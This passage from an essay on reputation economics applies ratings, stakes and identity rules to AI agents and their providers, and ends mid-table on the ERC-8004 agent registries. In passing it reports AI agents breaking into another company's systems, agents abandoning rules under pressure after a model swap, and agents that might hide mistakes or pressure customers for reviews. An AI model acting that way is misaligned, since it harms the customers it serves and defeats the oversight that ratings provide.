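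A newcomer with no record can charge only $10 in its first month, even if it works carefully, and so loses $20. The 20-cent premium it earns later exactly repays that loss over time. Shapiro therefore treats reputation as a capital asset, which a firm builds at a cost and can later "milk" by cutting quality while customers still trust it.

The premium is so small because customers discover the carelessness after one month. If they needed a year, it would rise to $2.54 a month. If each careless month had only a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, it would be $2. Better logs can therefore make honest service cheaper. So can a minimum standard, because a provider that can't cut quality as far gains less from exploiting its reputation. If a rule forced even the worst providers to spend $20 a month, the original premium would fall by half. But as Shapiro points out, the rule also removes cheap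 products that some customers prefer.

High prices attract competitors, who can't charge less without looking untrustworthy. In Klein and Leffler's account, they compete instead by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as signs, logos and advertising. The spending acts as collateral, and customers can infer from it that the firm expects to stay in business long enough to earn the money back.

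A high enough price keeps a firm honest only if the firm can't greatly expand its sales when it starts cheating, and this condition looks less likely to hold for software. At an interest rate of 5% per period, the increase has to stay below 20 times normal output. A factory would find it almost impossible to expand that much. A provider can copy an agent thousands of times at little cost, though it still has to find customers for the copies.

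### The condition for honesty

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let G be the one-time gain from cheating, L the income per period that a provider loses by it, and K the cost of starting again. Let δ be today's value of a dollar that arrives one period from now, which is below 1 because of interest and because the provider may not be in business by then. Honesty pays when

G < [δ/(1 − δ)] × L + K.

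Suppose δ is 0.99 per week, so δ/(1 − δ) is 99. If a good name brings in $20 a week and a provider caught stealing earns nothing afterwards, cheating costs it 99 × $20, or $1,980, so a $1,000 theft does not pay. But if the provider can return at once under a new name that earns $15 a week, it loses only $5 a week, or $495 in total, and the theft pays.

A one-in-four chance of discovery would have the same effect as the cheap new name, because the expected loss would again be $495, a quarter of $1,980. If the provider is less patient, with a δ of 0.98, losing the whole $20 a week costs it $980, and the theft pays even if it can never come back. Likewise, a start-up that doubts it will survive has less reason to protect its name than a bank does.

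Raising the cost of starting over under a new identity can make a provider honest again. In the example, a fee of just over $505 for each new identity would be enough, as would a long period without work. If a new name earned nothing for its first 42 weeks and $15 a week after that, the total loss would be slightly more than $1,000.

The rule also assumes that the relationship has no known end. If a provider announces that it will retire its bookkeeping agent on June 30, it has no future sales to protect in the last week. Customers who see this coming will leave a week early, which makes the week before that the last one, and so on back to the present. Klein and Leffler note that this happens only if customers know the date in advance. If they know only that the firm will close some day, the premium can still keep the provider honest, although a few unlucky customers will be cheated. The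 bakery can protect itself by cutting off the agent's access to its bank account well before June 30.

### Cheap new names

Klein and Leffler assumed that a cheater could not return to the same industry under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when it can, which is known as the whitewashing problem. They had in mind the auction sites and support forums of the early internet.

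In their model, a large group of players pair off at random each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats a cooperative partner, the cheater gets 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. A share α of the players leaves after each round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what players have done under each name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

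When names are permanent, players can be kept honest by a mild rule under which they cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. If players can change names freely, that rule fails because a cheater can return looking like a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating forever if anyone cheats once, but then a single mistake would end all cooperation.

A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them, which makes a fresh start unattractive. If a fraction α of the players leave each round, the average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α) instead of 1. When a tenth leave, the average payoff is about 0.95, and established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes,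 no equilibrium has a significantly higher average payoff.

The loss from open entry, though perhaps small at 5%, falls on honest newcomers, who are treated as badly as returning cheats because nobody can tell them apart. A newcomer who stays recovers some of that loss by exploiting later arrivals.

New agents would probably have to accept low prices, small accounts and late payment at first. The bakery might let an unknown bookkeeping agent pay only bills under $100 for its first few months. In the model, such slow starts are less efficient than arrangements in which established players receive what the newcomer gives up. Either way, a market open to every agent still has a barrier to entry, because a new agent may struggle to find work.

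An entry fee could replace the dues, but the right amount is hard to set. A fee of $505 might discourage a student with a promising agent, while a gang expecting to steal $50,000 would barely notice it. Friedman and Resnick show that a single fee can exclude honest players with little money and still fail to deter dishonest players who are rich.

They prefer what they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary checks each applicant's true identity and signs one certificate per person for each market. A technique called blind signatures keeps the applicant's new name secret from the intermediary. They compare it to signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never reads. The bakery would know that the provider could get only one such name among bookkeeping agents, but not who the provider was. Providers could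 still use ordinary names, but customers would distrust those names. In the model, once-in-a-lifetime identifiers restore almost complete cooperation without fees or dues.

To apply it to AI agents, the intermediary would have to certify the people who control each company, because a company can get new identities by setting up subsidiaries. The identifier must also follow the provider from one customer to the next. Hadfield and colleagues describe giving an agent a separate pseudonym for each business it deals with, which protects the bakery's privacy as a buyer, but a seller with the same protection could cheat each customer once under a different pseudonym.

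### Names for sale

A provider with a bad record can also buy somebody else's good one. If they exchange passwords privately, customers will see the same agent with the same five-star history and won't know that someone else now runs it.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) showed that when customers can't observe changes of ownership, a market for names will exist, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) reached a similar result in a model where a name's price rises after a success and falls after a failure. The earlier example suggests one way a dishonest buyer can get a good name. A name that brings in an extra $20 a week is worth about $2,000 to an honest buyer, but a thief who expects to take $5,000 from its trusting customers can outbid that buyer.

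Yet the ability to sell a name may also encourage good behavior. A provider about to retire has no future sales to protect, but it may keep its record clean so that it can sell its name. Friedman and Resnick cite another model by Tadelis in which private sales have this effect. But Filipovich (2000) found that in several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names did not improve the quality of what sellers provided and sometimes made outcomes worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, found that good sellers are more likely to find a buyer for their trademark when they retire, but that the trade can reduce what their reputation earns them while they work.

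Publishing every change of owner seems a simple remedy, and it need not destroy the value of a name for an honest provider that wants to sell its business. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) found that a provider can sell its reputation even when customers see the sale, because in equilibrium they expect the new owner to be good as well. When an agent has access to bank accounts, though, customers would be wise to be more cautious than those in the model and treat a new owner as a newcomer until it has its own record.

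### Why a better name can be more tempting

A good reputation gives a provider something to lose, but it also brings in customers, who hand over money, data and access. In the model in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), a better reputation raises both the income the provider would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal.

In the model, two numbers between 0 and 1 summarize a reputation. The level, F, is how favorable the ratings are. The maturity, M, is how much evidence supports them, with recent evidence counting most. Together they determine the volume of business an agent attracts, which in the numerical examples is √(F × M) as a share of the maximum. An agent with excellent ratings (F = 0.9) attracts 30% of the maximum volume if its record is thin (M = 0.1) and 90% if its record is long (M = 0.9).

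In each period, the agent's controller either stays honest or steals. If the controller stays honest, the agent earns a fee on each dollar it handles, and the controller chooses how much effort to put into the service. That effort affects future ratings. A controller who steals takes a share of the money the agent is handling at that moment, pays to start again, and continues with a damaged record or a new name.

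The conflict is easiest to see when reputations change so slowly that they are almost fixed. In Gatta and colleagues' main example, scaled so that the best possible reputation attracts $10,000 of business per period, an agent earns a fee of 6 cents per dollar or can steal 70 cents per dollar, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Six cents per period forever is worth 60 cents today, 10 cents less than a thief gets at once. Starting again under a new name costs $500, but honest work under that name is worth $54, so the net cost is $446. Theft therefore pays once the agent handles more than about $4,460 per period.

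| Business per period | Stake | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing once and starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | None | $1,200 | $954 |
| $8,000 | None | $4,800 | $5,154 |
| $8,000 | 10% of business | $4,560 | $4,351 |

The less reputable agent stays honest and the more reputable one steals, which is the reverse of what customers would expect from their ratings. The result depends on patience. If δ were 0.95, the fees on each dollar of business would be worth $1.20 today, and a better name would make honesty more attractive. In this slow-changing case without stakes, temptation grows with reputation when

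θ > f/(1 − δ),

where θ is the share that a thief can take and f is the fee.

Reputation may not keep a provider honest when its agent handles large sums for small fees. Suppose the bakery pays its bookkeeping provider $30 a month, and the agent pays $20,000 of bills, so the fee is 0.15% of the money. At a monthly δ of 0.99, staying honest is worth 15 cents to the provider for each dollar of monthly bills, while stealing is worth up to a dollar. An agent that only drafts the bakery's menus has far less to steal for the same fee. The bakery can reduce θ by capping payments and limiting them to suppliers it has paid before. Most established companies also fear prosecution, which the model leaves out because it is mainly about agents whose controllers nobody can identify.

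The simple rule becomes less reliable when reputations change faster. Gatta and colleagues checked it by solving the full model numerically. When each period's results changed the record by only 0.1%, the rule's boundary between honesty and theft almost matched the full solution. At 10% and 20%, the two boundaries differed more, and a better reputation could increase temptation for some agents and reduce it for others. In general, greater patience and larger stakes still reduced the range of reputations at which theft paid.

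In the full solution, forcing cheats to start under a new name also generally deterred theft better than letting them continue under the old one with a lower score. Whitewashing gains a cheat little in these examples because a new name starts at 0.01 for both level and maturity and attracts just 1% of the maximum business. Expulsion therefore takes away all the reputation earned under the old name. It would deter theft much less if customers welcomed newcomers, as they do in the example with the $15-a-week identity.

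### Stakes

A stake is money that a provider deposits and loses if it is found to have misbehaved. In the table, a stake equal to 10% of the agent's business is enough to keep the more reputable agent honest. It lowers the gain from theft by 10 cents per dollar, while tying up the money lowers the value of honest work by only 3 cents.

Gatta and colleagues also give a simple formula for a safe stake, which compares the gains from theft and honesty in a single period. With the same numbers, it gives a stake of about 61%. They describe this threshold as myopic because it ignores the future income that a thief gives up. With that income included, a stake of about 8% is enough in the slow-changing case. A marketplace that used the one-period formula there would tie up more than seven times as much money as it needed. The higher figure is more appropriate for a controller who doesn't care about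 the future at all.

A large stake has a cost even when it prevents theft, because the provider could have lent or invested the money. If that would have earned enough, a larger stake can make theft relatively more tempting for agents with a lot of business. In the slow-changing case, this effect never turns an honest agent into a thief, as long as the cost of tying up a dollar stays below the fee on a dollar of business. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens beyond that limit, where too large a stake might encourage theft.

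Stakes can also make honest service worse. Assuming that agents never steal, Gatta and colleagues proved that a larger stake never increases effort and can reduce it, because it makes each new customer less profitable. Effort also tends to rise as the record gets longer and to fall as ratings improve, since a provider with nearly perfect ratings has little to gain from better ones. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a marketplace should require the smallest stake that prevents theft.

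The model assumes that a provider that steals loses its stake, but in practice somebody has to decide what happened. Mittal suggests letting agents stake money on their claims and lose it after a confirmed "confident-wrong" result, but confirming one is difficult. If the bookkeeping agent pays a forged invoice that would have fooled most accountants, a strict rule would take a careful provider's deposit. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to bonds in one respect, since a fee doesn't require an authority to judge anyone's behavior.

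### When the model behind the name changes

Ratings describe an agent's past behavior, usually with an older model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether an agent behaves the same way after its provider replaces only the model. They gave three downloadable models from different developers the same role description, rules, and "memories" of having resisted pressure to cut corners.

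Across 5,760 runs covering 12 regulated fields, researchers first asked an agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a specific case and challenged its decision. They used a separate model to judge the answers. With every model, the agent first answered that it would follow the rules, but how often it did so under pressure varied by model. Replacing one model with another sometimes changed the agent's behavior significantly and sometimes made no measurable difference. Giving the models the same role and memories made one much more compliant and had a negligible effect on the other two.

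Switching to another developer's model is a bigger change than most updates, so these results may overstate the usual risk. Still, they show that an agent can keep its name, personality and instructions and yet behave differently, and that asking it whether it will behave well is a poor test. The bakery would learn more by testing the updated agent with a few forged invoices.

A provider can also exploit its reputation by quietly switching to a cheaper model, because its old ratings keep bringing in customers for a while.

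Mittal's proposal to expire old evidence at every version change would help customers who use ratings to predict how an agent will behave. But reputation also keeps providers honest because they are afraid to lose it. If every update erased the provider's whole record, a provider that updated its agent every two weeks would never have more than two weeks of reputation at risk. In the earlier example, that much reputation is worth about $40, which is too little to deter a $1,000 theft. Providers might also delay security fixes to keep their ratings.

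Keeping two records would be better. Ratings of the agent's accuracy would expire when the model changed, or at least count for much less. The provider's record of honesty would carry over, including whether it had announced earlier changes and tested them first. A long history of careful updates is weak evidence of how well the latest model reads invoices, but it is a reason to expect that the provider checked.

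### Who has something to lose

In these models, the party that decides whether to cheat also receives the future income. With AI agents, these may be different parties. The bookkeeping agent doesn't keep the $20 a week that its good reputation earns, and a particular copy of it may run for only a few minutes. The provider keeps the money, so the condition for honesty applies most directly to the provider.

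The threat of losing customers is enough to discourage a provider from cheating deliberately, such as by dropping the duplicate check. It works less directly on misconduct the provider didn't choose. It gives the provider good reason to test its agents, limit their permissions and shut down faulty copies, but it can't make the provider better at these things than current methods allow. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI had one of the most valuable names in the industry to protect.

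A provider could train or instruct the agent itself to protect its rating. This might make the agent more careful, but it might also teach it to hide mistakes or press customers for five-star reviews, because both improve the rating too.

Reputation is weakest when no identifiable person or company expects to benefit from the agent's future. Someone might release an agent anonymously and lose interest in it, or set it up to steal once and disappear. In such cases the bakery can't rely on anyone's fear of losing customers. A stake could still cover some of the bakery's loss if the rules required that it go to victims, even if it had deterred nobody.

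## Where online ratings have worked and where they were gamed

In the models of reputation, customers hear about bad service. Online marketplaces try to ensure this by asking buyers to rate sellers and showing the ratings to later buyers. If this works well enough, governments may not need to license sellers. *How the Internet, the Sharing Economy, and Reputational Feedback Mechanisms Solve the "Lemons Problem"* (Thierer, Koopman and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument for the "sharing economy", marketplaces such as Airbnb and Uber where strangers rent out rooms or give rides.

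Thierer and colleagues start from Akerlof's problem of unequal knowledge and argue that any gap in what buyers know is a business opportunity for someone who can fill it. Platforms filled it with ratings, identity checks and fraud-detection software. They conclude that unequal knowledge no longer justifies regulation, and that old rules, such as limits on the number of taxis, mostly protect established firms. When taxi companies complain that Uber escapes their rules, Thierer and colleagues think the government should relax the rules for everyone, which they call "deregulating down". Insurance, contracts and lawsuits would still deal with harm afterwards.

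Thierer and colleagues cite, among other evidence, Airbnb's record in 2013, when the company paid about 700 claims from hosts while serving some six million guests, a rate of 0.01%. But hosts' claims don't include guests' problems, such as filthy rooms. Hosts also had protections besides ratings. After a guest ransacked a host's home, Airbnb doubled its support staff, opened a 24-hour helpline and began insuring hosts, eventually for up to $1 million. Thierer and colleagues accept that people will try to rig ratings, and expect competition between platforms to keep improving the defenses.

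Some legal scholars are less confident in online ratings. Arbel (2019) argues that several distortions make ratings unreliable, and that anyone who wants them to replace law should proceed with "great caution". Ranchordás notes that the European Commission and the FTC have praised online ratings, but thinks both bodies overlooked evidence that ratings may fail to close the gap in knowledge or to manage risk. Much of this dispute is about facts, and researchers have had more than twenty years of marketplace data to test the competing claims.

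### What a good name earned on eBay

In the early 2000s, buyers and sellers on the auction site eBay could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after a completed sale. Each listing showed the seller's net score, which was the number of people who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. At least 15 studies looked at how these scores affected sales, with mixed results. Most of them compared existing sellers, and sellers with high scores also tend to write better descriptions and answer questions faster, so it was hard to tell how much of the difference in sales came from the score itself.

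*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured the value of a seller's reputation by having one dealer sell under several names. The dealer, co-author John Swanson, sold vintage postcards under an established name with a score above 2,000 and one negative rating. He prepared matched pairs of postcard lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to list under that name. He listed the other under one of seven new names. Each name had its own page design, and the two lots in a pair appeared in different weeks, so that buyers wouldn't notice they came from the same seller.

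Across 198 pairs, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established name an estimated 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a $15 lot, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% less to 19% more. Some of the difference may come from buyers who already knew the dealer. Earlier customers who had left feedback made up 24% of the bidders on the established name's lots and 11% on the new names' lots, counting each person once for every lot they bid on.

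Whether a premium of $1.20 per lot keeps a dealer honest depends on how many buyers the dealer can cheat before the first complaint appears. A dealer who takes $15 for a lot and ships nothing gains at most $15, which is the premium on 12 or 13 later lots. Cheating 50 buyers gains up to $750, which is more than twelve weeks of premiums at 50 lots a week. A dealer who plans to stay in business for years would still do better by shipping the postcards, but one who plans to quit next month would not.

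*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time. When a seller received a first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have about 163 after ten weeks of growth, or 43 after ten weeks of decline. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and hurt sales much less. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to quit, and just before quitting they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. This fits Shapiro's account of a firm that exploits its good name by cutting quality before it leaves the market. But the study was observational, so some sellers may have shipped late because their businesses were already failing.

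Resnick and colleagues also tested negative ratings by buying lots from three of the new names and leaving one or two complaints about each. The dealer then sold 35 more matched pairs. The names with complaints sold 14 lots and the names without sold 16, a surprisingly small difference that could easily be chance. Yet buyers had good reason to care about such complaints. In one day of eBay sales from 1999, among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, those who already had a neutral or negative rating drew another in 2.5% of sales, while those who had none drew one in 0.7%.

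Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score, which hardly differed, and never clicked through to the complaints. They cite an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's work, which found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003. A marketplace can therefore collect useful warnings but display them so poorly that buyers miss them. Buyers may also have distrusted these complaints because they were vague and came from accounts with no history.

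Resnick and colleagues thought eBay's system worked better than it should have. They called this "Yhprum's Law", Murphy's Law with the name spelled backward.

### Adding a refund

eBay later added a buyer protection program to its ratings. According to *Reputation and Regulations*, the program reduced the extra price that sellers with a reputation badge could charge. That makes sense, because a buyer who can get a refund has less reason to pay more for a trusted name. But a smaller premium also gives sellers less to lose, so Klein and Leffler's theory might lead one to expect more cheating. Instead, sellers' quality rose and low-quality sellers left the site at a higher rate.

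A likely explanation is that a refund also lowers the gain from cheating, if the seller has to pay it. A seller who must return the $15 has little reason to keep the postcards.

Buyers who feel protected by a refund guarantee may stop checking sellers, which can attract dishonest sellers. On Eachnet.com, an early Chinese equivalent of eBay, stronger buyer protection was associated with less favorable seller ratings and slower growth. Who pays for the refund probably matters a great deal, because a guarantee that the platform pays for, without pursuing the seller, could make cheating easier.

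### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Officials can also produce ratings. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. Within two months, the county had a rule requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest health inspection in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results. Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule, and until they did, restaurants there could choose whether to post their grades.

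Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection records, confidential sales-tax data and hospital admissions to measure the effects of restaurant hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, an A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

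Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the 20% figure in 61% of the debates it identified. The researchers had wanted to use hospital admissions to judge a grading trial in Seattle, but admissions varied so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect, so they wondered how Jin and Leslie had detected one.

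Ho and colleagues used 26 years of hospital data instead of five and found another explanation. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before the grades were introduced, and illness in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. They also applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading and found the same apparent effect.

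In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) reported that illness in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grade cards might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. That is possible, but the end of a regional outbreak would produce the same pattern even if the cards had no effect, so the claim that they reduced illness is now weak.

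It is also unclear why inspection scores rose. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens were cleaner, not that inspectors had become more generous once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. Without that evidence, either explanation could be right. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue result, which remains the best evidence that customers used the grades. Homeowners choosing a contractor online, by contrast, ignored license badges, perhaps because a badge shows only that a contractor passed, while letter grades let customers compare restaurants.

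### Silence and retaliation

On eBay, only about half of buyers left feedback, and they rated sellers negatively about 1% of the time. This is partly because most sales go well, but disappointed buyers may also say nothing, which can leave a poor seller with a nearly perfect score. Suppose a seller disappoints 5% of 1,000 buyers. If half of the satisfied buyers leave a positive rating but only a tenth of the disappointed ones leave a negative one, the seller gets 475 positive ratings and 5 negative ones, a score of 99.0%. A seller who disappoints twice as many buyers scores 97.8%, a difference few buyers would notice.

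Missing ratings can be informative. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis counted a seller's positive ratings as a share of all sales, including unrated ones. Chicago Booth, the business school, illustrates this with two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative. One made 120 sales and the other 150. Both score 99% as a share of ratings, but 83% and 66% as a share of sales.

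Nosko and Tadelis tested this measure in an experiment that moved better sellers up eBay's search results for some buyers, and found that this was beneficial. eBay did not have to show anyone the score, which makes it harder for sellers to manipulate. If sellers knew about it, they might pester every buyer for a rating, and a missing rating would no longer be a useful sign of a bad sale.

Some buyers also kept quiet out of fear that the seller would answer a complaint with a negative rating, which was a real threat to people who also sold things on eBay. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) used laboratory experiments to test ways to prevent this by changing how feedback reaches each side. One remedy is blind feedback, in which neither side sees the other's rating until both have submitted theirs or the time for rating has run out, so a seller cannot retaliate for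 a complaint. They found that changes to the flow of feedback made ratings more accurate, increased trust and made trade more efficient.

eBay took a blunter approach in May 2008 and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings at all. According to Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, the overall quality of the marketplace improved as a result. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) also found that more accurate reports on eBay sellers led to better outcomes. They attribute this mainly to existing sellers behaving better, because they did not see the rise in departures that would have occurred if bad sellers had been driven out.

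That is encouraging because it means better feedback can improve a provider as well as expose it. But removing the threat of retaliation doesn't make everyone candid. On Airbnb, 20% of guests who privately told the company they would not recommend a host still gave a favorable public rating. They may find it awkward to criticize someone whose home they have stayed in.

### Five stars for everyone

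Scores can also drift upward over the years. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. Some of this reflects better service. But an earlier version about one marketplace, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the increase there to raters applying lower standards.

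Their explanation is that giving a bad rating has drawbacks for the rater, and that what counts as bad depends on what everybody else gives. Suppose a customer thinks a bookkeeper's work deserves four stars. If the average is 4.2, four stars is a mild criticism. If the average is 4.8, it looks like a warning and might lose the bookkeeper work, so a kind customer, or one who wants to avoid an argument, gives five. That raises the average, which makes four stars look even worse when the next customer has to choose. In the end nearly everyone gets five stars, as on Uber.

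Raters were candid when the marketplace introduced a new kind of feedback that only it could see, but scores began to inflate after it suddenly made this feedback public. A platform may therefore learn more by keeping some ratings private and using them to decide whom to rank highly or remove, much as Nosko and Tadelis used customers' silence. Customers would then have to trust the platform's judgment, since they couldn't check those ratings themselves.

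### Bought reviews

Some Amazon sellers have paid people to buy their products and post favorable reviews. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied products whose sellers recruited these reviewers in large private groups on Facebook and other sites. Because the reviewers really had bought the products, a check for a genuine purchase would not expose the fraud.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* compares these products' ratings and sales ranks over time. The average rating and the number of reviews rose significantly after the recruiting, but only for a short time. The researchers used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to test whether the reviews increased sales, and found that they did, by a large amount. In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, an overview of the same work, He and colleagues point out that sellers bought reviews for many kinds of products, including some that already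 had many reviews and high ratings. Shoppers therefore can't avoid fake reviews by sticking to popular products.

Suppose a pair of headphones sells for $30, costs $12 to make and ship, and carries a marketplace fee of $4.50. A seller who refunds the reviewer in full loses $16.50 on each fake review, and writing the review adds very little to that. Fifty reviews therefore cost about $825. If the reviews bring in 100 extra sales at a profit of $13.50 each, the seller earns $1,350 and comes out about $525 ahead.

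Language models can write fluent reviews in many styles for almost nothing, so clumsy or repeated wording is no longer a reliable sign of a fake. Cheap AI writing removes most of the cost of a fake review on a site where anyone can post, but it saves the seller in the headphones example very little, because somebody still has to buy the headphones. Detecting AI-written text would not solve the problem on either kind of site, since an honest customer may use AI to tidy up a review and a paid reviewer can write one by hand.

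The FTC's rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 2024, targets deceptive reviews whatever tool was used to write them. It bans reviews by people who don't exist, including those invented with AI, and reviews by people who never used the product. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. A business that knowingly breaks the rule risks a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

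If each fake review counts as a violation, even rare penalties should deter a company that the FTC can reach. The headphone seller gains $10.50 per fake review, so a $50,000 penalty makes the scheme unprofitable if it is imposed for more than about one in every 5,000 fake reviews. But the same penalty won't deter a seller who is abroad, has no American assets and can open a new account. Buying reviews was already illegal when He and colleagues found large groups doing it openly enough for researchers to watch. Sellers beyond the FTC's reach probably have more to fear from the marketplace, which can withhold their payments and close their accounts.

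### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

A truthful rating can also do harm. New York and Pennsylvania published report cards to show patients the heart surgery results of individual surgeons and hospitals. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) warned in *Is More Information Better?* that such report cards may encourage surgeons and hospitals to turn away difficult cases.

A surgeon can lower the death rate among their patients by turning away those at high risk. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 who each have a 10% risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 die. If the surgeon turns away ten of the high-risk patients, the expected death rate falls to 2.0%, even though the surgeon is no more skilled and those ten people still need an operation. Statisticians can adjust for differences in risk, but a surgeon who examines a patient may notice dangers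 that are missing from the data.

Dranove and colleagues studied national records of elderly Medicare patients and found that the report cards did lead doctors and hospitals to select patients. The cards also led to patients being treated at hospitals better suited to them. On balance, though, patients used more medical resources and their health outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest. The researchers concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

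This happened without anyone faking anything. A bookkeeping provider could similarly improve its published error rate by accepting only bakeries with tidy accounts, leaving owners with disorganized receipts to manage on their own. Publishing how many customers a provider turns away would help, as would comparing providers on the same set of accounts.

### When ratings work

Thierer and colleagues were right that ratings can make strangers trustworthy, but the evidence supports this only under certain conditions, one of which is frequent transactions. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimated that 25 transactions are enough to tell a good eBay seller from a bad one with more than 95% likelihood, even though the ratings are biased. A dealer who sells 50 lots a week reaches that number in days, while a house painter with ten customers a year would need two and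 a half years, assuming each job is as informative as an eBay sale.

Repeat customers help too. In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), Jin and Leslie found that a restaurant's incentive to stay clean varied with how many repeat customers its area had. Belonging to a chain also gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Posting grades still improved hygiene scores significantly, so these incentives had left room for improvement.

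Customers must also be able to judge quality soon after they pay. A collector can check the postcards against their description when they arrive, but a diner can't see bacteria and may blame the wrong meal for an illness. When customers can't judge quality, an expert has to do it for them, as the health inspectors did in Los Angeles. The inspectors' grades are more like compulsory exam results than customer reviews, so the grades' success only partly supports letting customers replace officials.

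For ratings to work, identities have to last or be expensive to replace. eBay let people register again under a new name, but with a score of zero. When Swanson sold postcards, a‌ newcomer's score meant prices about 8% lower and some lost sales. These are the "dues" that Friedman and Resnick predicted, and they are small enough that a cheat who had taken several hundred dollars might willingly pay them.

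Ratings should come only from verified transactions. eBay accepted ratings only after a completed sale, so a rival could not post a hundred complaints for free. But Resnick and colleagues planted false complaints by buying some of the postcards in their study, and Amazon sellers planted false praise in much the same way. Verification makes lying more expensive, so it is most useful where the purchase costs more than the lie is worth, and much less useful for a service that costs a few cents.

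Finally, someone has to police the ratings system. eBay's ratings improved because the company kept changing them. It displayed the percentage of negative ratings, stopped sellers from retaliating, and protected buyers who had been cheated. But platforms that earn a commission on every sale also earn it on the bad ones, and expelling a popular seller costs them money. Nosko and Tadelis identify a reason to do it anyway, since a buyer may judge the whole platform by a single bad purchase. Platforms have the most reason to worry about this when buyers can go elsewhere.

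## Ratings for AI agents in the first open registries

eBay could repair its ratings because one company ran the site, saw every sale and could change the rules. ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents that went live on January 29, 2026, tries to do without such a company. Anyone can register an agent under it, and almost anyone can rate one. The designers' announcement, *ERC-8004*, describes it as a way for agents from different organizations to find, choose and deal with each other without already trusting each other. The bakery faces that problem when it comes across an unknown bookkeeping agent.

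### How the registries work

ERC-8004 keeps its records on blockchains, which are public databases with identical copies on many independent computers. People pay a small fee to add an entry, and nobody can delete an old one. Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base have the most registrations, and each has its own set of registries.

The identity registry gives an agent a number and a link to a file, stored elsewhere, where the owner describes the agent and lists its services. In the reputation registry, a reviewer posts a number and can add a link to evidence and two short labels for what the number measures, such as "uptime". A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but the entry stays visible. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as someone else repeating an agent's work. It was not yet running on any of the three chains in mid-May 2026, according to *Can Trustless Agents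 Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Until it is, ERC-8004 combines voluntary registration with a reputation system, and nobody tests an agent before it is listed.

An owner can transfer an agent's identity to someone else, along with its ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) tracks the first 10,000 agents, all registered within 7.7 hours of the launch. In about two weeks, 1,816 of them changed hands at least once. Many such transfers are probably innocent. On Base, for instance, an account linked to a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate accounts. The blockchain records each transfer, so a careful customer can treat a new owner as a newcomer. Customers in Tadelis's models can't do this because sales of names are hidden. But a seller can keep a transfer off the record by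 handing over the secret key that controls the account.

An AI developer pointed out in the discussion of *ERC-8004* that replacing the model behind an agent leaves no record in the agent's identity. Customers may therefore not notice that the ratings describe an older model.

### Mostly empty listings

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to May 13, 2026. In the table, "flagged" reviewers are those they suspect are Sybil identities, meaning multiple accounts that one party controls but presents as independent.

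| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
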